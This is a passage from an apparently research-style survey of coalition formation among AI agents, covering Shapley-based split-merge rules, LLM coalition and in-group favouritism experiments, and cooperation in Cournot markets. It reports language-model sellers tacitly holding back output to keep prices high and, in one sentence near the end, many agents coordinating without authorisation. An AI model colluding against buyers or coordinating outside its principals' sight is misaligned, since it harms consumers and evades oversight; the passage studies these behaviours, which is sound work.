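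Their example of a game that fails this condition has the same pattern as the merger paradox, in which three agents do better together than separately, but any two do better separately than as a pair. In the market, every sequence still ends with all three sellers together, but only because three coalitions may merge at once.

In *Split-Merge Dynamics for Shapley-Fair Coalition Formation* (Zhu and Han, 2026), only two coalitions can merge at a time, and only if their total reward rises. The final structure therefore depends on where the process starts. Three sellers who start separately stay separate, because merging any two of them would lose money. If two of them start as a pair, the third joins them, because the total reward rises.

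Their rule for splitting is also different. A coalition expels any member with a negative Shapley value, meaning one that on average lowers the reward of the teammates it joins. If any remaining member then has a negative value, the coalition breaks up into single agents. However, the rule doesn't detect agents that would gain by leaving. In the pair, each seller's Shapley value is 8, so the rule keeps them together although each would earn 9 alone.

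Both sets of results assume that a coalition's reward doesn't depend on how outsiders are grouped. When it does depend on that, a merger can benefit the groups that merge but lower the total reward of all coalitions. This matters for Zhu and Han's proof that their process settles down, which uses a score that first counts negative Shapley values and then that total. In the first section's contest between two pairs, one pair raises its own reward from −2 to 2 by sharing a controller, but the total for all four agents falls from −4 to −8. The score can then go down, so the proof doesn't cover such cases.

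### What breaks a coalition up

A stable coalition may become unstable when a new competitor arrives. Suppose three sellers share a controller and earn 12 each, and a fourth seller enters the market alone. The newcomer earns 16, and each member's reward falls to 5.33. If the members separated, each would earn 5.76, so the coalition breaks up unless it can admit the newcomer. If the newcomer foresees this, it has good reason to join, because it would earn 9 in a coalition of four and 5.76 if everyone separated.

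A larger coalition can survive the same shock. When a seventh seller enters a market with a coalition of six, each member's reward falls from 6 to 2.67, but each would get only 2.25 if they all separated. The coalition therefore holds, and the newcomer can stay outside it and keep its reward of 16. The two cases differ because a merger of six out of seven sellers is large enough to be profitable, while a merger of three out of four is not.

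Coalitions last longer when leaving them involves some overhead, such as the effort of searching for new partners. *Coalitional Games in MISO Interference Channels* (Mochaourab and Jorswieck, 2014) studies radio transmitters that can cooperate to reduce interference with one another. It counts a coalition structure as unstable only if the agents that leave gain more than the overhead of leaving. In the three-seller market under δ, a seller gains 4 by leaving the coalition of all three, so an overhead of 4 or more would keep the coalition together. Software agents can probably find and switch partners with little effort, so their coalitions may need other protection, such as a notice period or a fee for leaving.

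Some groups have no stable arrangement. In one of Bloch's examples, agent a most wants to pair with b, b with c, and c with a. Whichever pair forms, one of its members prefers the agent left out, and that agent would accept. Bloch shows that if agents respond only to the current situation and ignore past offers, any equilibrium requires some of them to randomise. He adds that the problem would disappear if they could bargain over shares, since an agent could then offer its partner a larger share to stay.

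### Learning to negotiate for a place in a team

*Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bachrach, Everett and colleagues, 2020) describes an early experiment that tested whether learning agents could form teams without programmed bargaining rules. Five agents had weights that averaged about 6, and a team needed a total weight of 15 to win a reward. In one version, a randomly chosen agent proposed a team and a division of the reward, which took effect if every proposed member accepted. If any member refused, either another round began or the game ended and no one received anything. In the other version, agents moved around a grid, gathered in coloured patches and announced how much of the reward they wanted.

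The agents trained together for 500,000 games. Bachrach and colleagues then compared groups of five learning agents with groups in which a hand-written program replaced one agent. The learning agents won 20.3% of the available reward on average, compared with 17.8% for a program that demanded shares in proportion to weight and 18.5% for one that used Shapley values. (Five agents dividing one reward can't average more than 20% each, so the first figure must be slightly off.) The programs were simple, and the researchers say a better-designed one might win.

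The learned divisions were close to the Shapley value in both versions. They were furthest from it when some agents had much stronger bargaining positions than others. The strong agents then got less than their Shapley value and the weak ones got more. Telling the agents everyone's Shapley values didn't change this, so the cause was probably the bargaining rules or the learning process rather than an inability to judge who was strong. The heaviest agent's share also dropped sharply when it started far from the patches, because the others had time to form a team without it.

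These agents had no reason to stay out of a team, because only one team could win and everyone else got nothing. The experiment therefore shows that agents can learn to compete for places in a team, but not whether they would learn to stay out and benefit from others' cooperation.

### Coalitions of language models

*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) studied six language-model agents, two each running the 2024 versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. The agents had to group themselves to answer questions that required mathematics, factual knowledge or logic. In each round, every agent considered whether to change groups, and one agent could move. An episode ended when no agent chose to move. If this hadn't happened after 30 rounds, the episode was stopped and counted as unstable.

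The researchers compared several ways of making these decisions, running 400 episodes for each. Their method, Coalition-of-Thought, prompts an agent to compare the two groups' skills, look for gaps and overlaps, estimate how well each group would do, consider the overhead of coordination, and then state a preference.

| How agents chose groups | Stable episodes | Accuracy of answers |
|---|---|---|
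| At random | 28.3% | 58% |
| Highest immediate reward per member | 52.1% | 69% |
| Direct question to the model | 41.8% | 72% |
| General step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% | 75% |
| Several lines of reasoning and a majority vote | 62.7% | 77% |
| Coalition-of-Thought | 73.2% | 81% |

Stability fell as the number of agents grew, from 82.3% with four agents to 57.2% with ten. Groups made up only of Claude agents were stable more often than mixed groups (81.2%) but answered less accurately (74%).

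Guo and colleagues judged whether a final grouping was stable by asking each agent three times whether it would prefer another group and taking the majority answer. They didn't check whether moving would have raised the agent's reward, which is easy to calculate from their reward formula. A group's worth is the average of its best scores in the three skills, minus a coordination penalty of 0.15 × (number of members)^1.3, and members share it equally. With the reported scores, an agent earns between 0.51 and 0.57 alone. In the best possible pair, each member earns only 0.19, and members of larger groups earn even less.

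By the experiment's own formula, then, the only Nash-stable outcome is for all six agents to work alone. The episodes ended with 2.8 groups on average, so at most 36% of them can have ended that way. At least half of the episodes that counted as stable must have ended with agents in groups they would have gained by leaving.

The 73.2% therefore measures how often the models stopped asking to move. This figure is useful to a designer who wants teams that stay together, and accuracy also rose with the structured prompt. But the figure isn't evidence that the models found groupings that suited their interests. Guo and colleagues conclude that consistent preferences matter more for stability than rational ones. That conclusion follows partly from the design of their test, because an agent that gives consistent answers is more likely to confirm its earlier choice when asked again.

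### Do agents care how outsiders are grouped?

Guo and colleagues model the agents as players in a hedonic game, because an agent's performance depends on its teammates and not on how the other groups are organised. This is reasonable for their task, since each group answers by itself and the reward formula has no term for other groups.

The assumption is less safe once groups share resources. The researchers say an agent can belong to only one group at a time because computing budgets and the rate at which agents can call a model are limited. If several groups drew on the same budget or rate limit, each group's speed would depend on how many other groups there were and how heavily they used it.

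Where groups compete directly, a hedonic game can't represent the agents' preferences. In the three-seller market, if the other two would be separate, a seller ranks being all together first (12), then being alone (9), then being in a pair (8). If the other two would share a controller, it ranks being alone first (16), then being all together (12), then being in a pair (8). A hedonic game can include only one of these rankings, and a coalition of all three is Nash-stable under the first but not the second.

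Language models would also find it hard to take such effects into account in this set-up. The Coalition-of-Thought prompt lists the members and skills of the agent's current group and of the group it might join. It doesn't include how the remaining agents are grouped or what they might do after the move, so a seller given this prompt couldn't tell whether leaving was worth 9 or 16.

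## Do AI agents favour their own group when no controller makes them?

The theory so far assumes that agents cooperate within a group because a controller or a binding agreement makes them, and that groups compete because nothing binds them to each other. But language-model agents that decide for themselves may favour their own group without being told to, and may cooperate with outsiders whom the theory treats as rivals. They may do so out of loyalty or goodwill, but they may also be following a hint in the prompt, repeating patterns from human writing, or behaving alike because they are copies of one model.

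### Group labels and shared history

People often favour their own group even when an experimenter has assigned the groups arbitrarily, and earlier studies reported the same of language models. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) looked for the cause using fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. In the basic design, eight agents belong to two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divides ten points between two others, one from each group, and a log records what it gave and received. Each agent then divides points again under conditions that differ in one respect, such as whether it can see the log or the group labels. Chen measures favouritism as the points an agent gives to the member of its own group minus the points it gives to the outsider.

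In the earlier studies, the agent lost nothing by favouring its own group, because it couldn't keep any points. Chen also ran a version in which the agent could keep points. The table shows how much favouritism a label alone produces and how much ten rounds of shared history add.

| Model | Label alone, giving is free | Label alone, giving is costly | Added by history, giving is free | Added by history, giving is costly |
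|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

When Terra loses nothing by giving, a label alone makes it give its own group nearly everything. When giving leaves Terra with less, most of its favouritism comes from the history of the ten rounds. In 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, that history adds about 3.5 to 8 points when giving leaves the model with less. The effect also extends to strangers who have the group's label but took no part in the rounds.

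Part of this shift occurs because agents without a history kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points on average, depending on the model, and so had fewer left to divide unequally. In one test, they kept about four points and gave their own group about 2.6 more than the other, so their own group received roughly 72% of what they gave away. In the free version, a 6-point label effect corresponds to a share of 80%. The label's influence on how agents divide what they give therefore fell much less than the scores did.

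### Copying the group

To find out what agents take from their history, Chen replaced the real log with invented ones, hid the labels and made giving costly.

| Model | Each group favoured itself | Everyone divided evenly | The agent's group favoured the other group | Teammate was mean, outsider was generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
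| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2 | 0.9 | −5.4 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

All the models favoured the other group after seeing their own group do so, which is hard to explain by loyalty. Chen concludes that agents copy the behaviour they have seen. In live play, Astra divided its points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, so its agents had no favouritism to copy until Chen showed them some. Opus copied generosity towards outsiders but hardly copied favouritism towards its own side. In the last column, the log showed groups favouring their own members, but one teammate had been mean to the agent and one outsider had been generous to it. The 11 stronger OpenAI models sided with that outsider, while the four smallest sided with the teammate.

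The reversal is also evidence against one form of imitation because, as Chen points out, a model reciting research on human group bias would keep favouring its own group. But models could still have learned to conform from human writing. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) found a preference for one's own group in four collections of text used to train language models, and 44 of the models it tested showed this preference about as strongly as human writers. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that models follow a majority from their own group more readily than one from another group, even when the groups are just labelled Blue and Green. The effect was strongest when the majority were other AIs.

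Shared training can't explain why Chen's agents preferred one group to the other, because both groups in a society ran on the same model. The wording of the prompt is a more serious concern, since rewriting it in plain prose reduced the history effect on GPT-4.1 mini from 3.8 points to about zero. Chen therefore makes the strong claim about history only for the nine models on which the effect held under all four wordings.

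### Would the agents leave?

The tests of coalition stability described earlier assume that agents leave a group when they would gain by it. In another of Chen's experiments, three groups had unequal wealth, and agents were offered free moves to another group, keeping their own wealth. Agents on eight of the fifteen OpenAI models accepted none of these offers, and agents on six others accepted at most 10%. Staying may have been rational, since moving brought no wealth by itself and their old teammates had been generous. But when the richest other group invited them, 93% of GPT-4o agents and all GPT-4o mini agents accepted, compared with at most 3% of agents on six of the stronger models.

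Mistreatment broke up groups much more effectively. On 14 of the 15 models, 92–100% of agents gave up three of their ten points to leave after two teammates had targeted them for five rounds and the rest of the group had gone along with it. When agents stayed, a public reprimand of the offenders by the rest of the group repaired the most damage. Fifteen rounds after the mistreatment ended, Terra's favouritism towards its own group was 9.3 after a reprimand, 6.9 if the offenders had returned the points, 6.1 after an apology and 2.3 if nobody did anything. This fits Chen's explanation, because a reprimand shows the agent how the group as a whole behaves.

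### Does competition between groups increase cooperation?

One theory of human behaviour holds that people cooperate most when they meet repeatedly and their group also has rivals. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) tested this on three small models, with six copies of one model in each tournament. The agents played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Two agents who both cooperated got 3 points each, and two who both defected got 1 each. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got nothing. In two of the three conditions, the agents formed two teams of three. The last three columns show how often each model cooperated, averaged over five tournaments.

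| Condition | Opponents | Goal in the prompt | Qwen3 | Phi-4 | Cogito |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated interaction | Everyone, without teams | Highest personal score | 22% | 21% | 50% |
| Group competition | The other team | Highest group score | 23% | 13% | 59% |
| Both | Both teams | Highest group and personal score | 32% | 43% | 55% |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most when the conditions were combined. Cogito didn't, and it also understood the game least well.

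These results don't show that rivalry caused the increase, because the prompts also changed the agents' goal. An agent that wants a high group score should cooperate with a teammate even without a rival team, because cooperating raises the pair's total from 5 to 6 if the teammate cooperates and from 2 to 5 if it defects. Teammates also play each other only in the combined condition. If Qwen3 still cooperated with outsiders 23% of the time and all matches were equally long, it would need to cooperate with teammates only about 46% of the time to average 32%. Tonini and Galke attribute the increase mainly to matches within teams.

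In the first round of each match, the prompt hid the opponent's identity. Qwen3 cooperated in 39% of these rounds in the combined condition, compared with 26–27% in the others, and Phi-4 showed a similar increase. In the combined condition, two of an agent's five possible opponents are teammates, so an agent that cares about the group score has more reason to risk cooperating, even if it is no kinder to strangers. To isolate the effect of rivalry, an experiment would need teams that share a score but have no rival teams.

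Changing only the agents' goal can greatly change their behaviour. *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) simulated five agents that used energy to generate text and shut down when they ran out. When prompted to maximise everyone's total energy instead of their own, they began donating energy to revive others, and sometimes shut down as a result.

### Cooperation between rival sellers

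In the market experiments, agents had no teams, and each seller competed with all the others. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) used agents running Gemini Pro. With two sellers, its Cournot market is the example market with 15 in place of 12, so an agent that sells q earns q × (15 − total quantity). In equilibrium, each agent sells 5 and earns 25. If a controller ran both, each would sell 3.75 and earn 28.1.

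Both agents started by selling 5. The first cut its sales to 4, and the second followed a round later. By the fifth round both were selling 3.75. When the experimenters made the rival sell 5.625, the agent responded by selling 5, and it returned to 3.75 after the rival cut its sales. Cooperation faded towards the end of the game. The agent sold 4.5 in round 9 and 5.25 in the final round.

Yao and colleagues describe this behaviour with a weight θ that an agent puts on the other's reward. (Their formula also has a penalty for unequal quantities.) Selling one more unit changes the agent's own reward at a rate of 15 − 2q_i − q_j and costs the other agent q_j, so the choice of q_i implies that

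θ = (15 − 2q_i − q_j) / q_j.

An agent that sells 4 when its rival sells 5 has θ = 2/5 = 0.4. A pure rival has θ = 0, and a controller acting for both has θ = 1.

The agents had a good deal of help in cooperating. When prompted to maximise only the current round's reward, they settled at the ordinary equilibrium. When simply prompted to maximise their total over all rounds, they changed their choices slowly, and the result depended on where they started. The published prompt for cooperation comes from the second game, in which agents bid for shares of a resource. It includes an explanation that everyone gains if all bids fall together, and advice to signal with a low bid, match low bids and punish high ones. The resulting cooperation shows that the model can carry out this strategy, but not that it would choose it unprompted. All the agents also ran on the same model and assumed that their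 rivals were in the same position as themselves. That assumption is more likely to be right about an agent with the same training than about a stranger.

In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) gave language models less guidance. Their agents chose quantities and investments and had to work out from the results how the market responded. The models, especially GPT-4, competed effectively against programs that always played the equilibrium or their best reply, but when they played each other, they sold less than in equilibrium and kept prices high. (The main text puts the highest prices at 200% of the equilibrium level, and the abstract at 200% above it.) A fixed habit of selling little wouldn't explain why the models behaved differently with different opponents. The result doesn't require goodwill either, since a selfish seller that expects its rivals to respond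 can profit from holding back. When the researchers made the few largest firms play best replies, prices returned to the competitive level.

### What this does to the predictions

If separate sellers already hold back, a controller has less to add. In the three-seller market, suppose every controller puts the same weight θ on the other controllers' rewards. With k controllers, each sells 12/(k + 1 + θ(k − 1)), which gives these rewards:

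| θ | Each of three separate sellers | Two separate sellers combined | The same two after merging | One controller for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 18 | 16 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 11.5 | 23 | 17.6 | 36 |
| 1 | 12 | 24 | 18 | 36 |

The merger paradox worsens as θ rises from 0 to 1, because the loss to two sellers that merge grows from 2 to 6. The gain from putting all three under one controller falls from 9 to zero. Leaving such a coalition also becomes safer. A seller that expects the others to separate too would earn 9 among pure rivals, but 12 if everyone continued to hold back, which matches its equal share of the coalition's profit. Buyers could then pay the prices a single controller would set, even though no coalition exists.

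However, a model's θ changes with circumstances. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, it fell near the end of the game and after a rival sold too much. Cooperation also broke down when sellers differed greatly or when several agents could see only the total quantity. In CoopEval's games without a mechanism for cooperation, most models defected nearly every time. Treating agents as rivals therefore seems reasonable for single encounters and for contests with programs that play best replies, but less reliable when similar models meet repeatedly and can watch each other.

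### Cooperation as a habit

Some cooperation doesn't respond to incentives. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five models in a game where six players each start with 40 units and have ten rounds to put a total of 120 into a common pool. If they fall short, there is a known probability that everyone loses their remaining units. When that probability is zero, contributing brings no benefit, but four of the five models still contributed.

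Removing moral language from the prompt didn't change this. Adding that only the agent's own payoff mattered reduced the wasted contributions of most models, so they had partly been assuming a goal that the prompt didn't specify. When scripted partners never contributed, the target was impossible to reach and the best reply was to contribute nothing, but no model did so consistently. Their contributions look more like default behaviour than loyalty or strategy, although Huynh and colleagues note that the base prompt also implied equal shares.

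AI agents don't always favour their own group. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, placed 41 open-weight models in games between two groups of five. In one game, agents could keep their points, put them in their own group's pool, which doubled them, or put them in a pool for everyone, which increased them by half. All ten agents do best if everyone gives to their own group's pool, but an agent gets back only 0.4 points for each point it gives. Play came close to the joint optimum 2.4% of the time, compared with 64% in a game where high effort was in each agent's own interest if the others also made it.

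### How group size changes what agents settle on

Agents can also end up with a common policy that nobody chose and few would have chosen alone. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies this with the naming game. At each step, two randomly paired agents each pick one of two words, gaining 100 points if they match and losing 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. Only 1,365 different memories are possible, so the researchers measured how each of four models would choose given each one, then used the results to simulate large populations without running the model each time.

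In populations of 24, interaction could strengthen or reverse the agents' initial preference, or create one where there had been none. GPT-4o agents, for example, had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but larger populations of them settled on "African" more reliably.

| Number of agents | Populations that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

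A few chance matches early on can decide the outcome in a small population, but in a large one chance averages out, as in the mean-field models, and any systematic bias decides it. A model that has no preference when its memory is empty can still favour one word once its memory contains both. The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. With Llama, one preference reversed only in populations of six or more. An owner who tests a few agents may therefore see a different convention from the one that thousands would adopt.

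Group loyalty doesn't cause this, since the prompt doesn't mention a population. Flint and colleagues can't separate the influence of human text from that of later training or the prompt. But human text alone can't explain the results, because models with nearly identical initial preferences between "her" and "his" settled on opposite words. Each population consisted of copies of one model, so mixed populations might behave differently.

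Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean only a mismatch between individual preferences and the group's outcome. Anthropic used the word in its usual sense when it reported in 2026 that teams of agents find less ethical but more effective solutions. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) compared populations of 20 to 500 agents and found that, as size increased, the majority's influence stayed the same or grew slightly, while the agents' built-in bias tended to matter less. Kumar and colleagues found no clear effect of group size on cooperation, but they tested only a narrow range of sizes.

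Groups can also form without anyone assigning them. In July 2026, many OpenAI agents with separate tasks coordinated without authorisation, as the evaluation organisation METR reported that August. Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues cite the incident in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) as behaviour that tests of individual agents can't reveal. They simulated 100 simple learning agents with arbitrary group labels, and some of the agents overestimated how much they agreed with their own group. Depending on how strong and common this bias was, the population could split into camps unrelated to the labels, or trust could divide along group lines even where opinions didn't.
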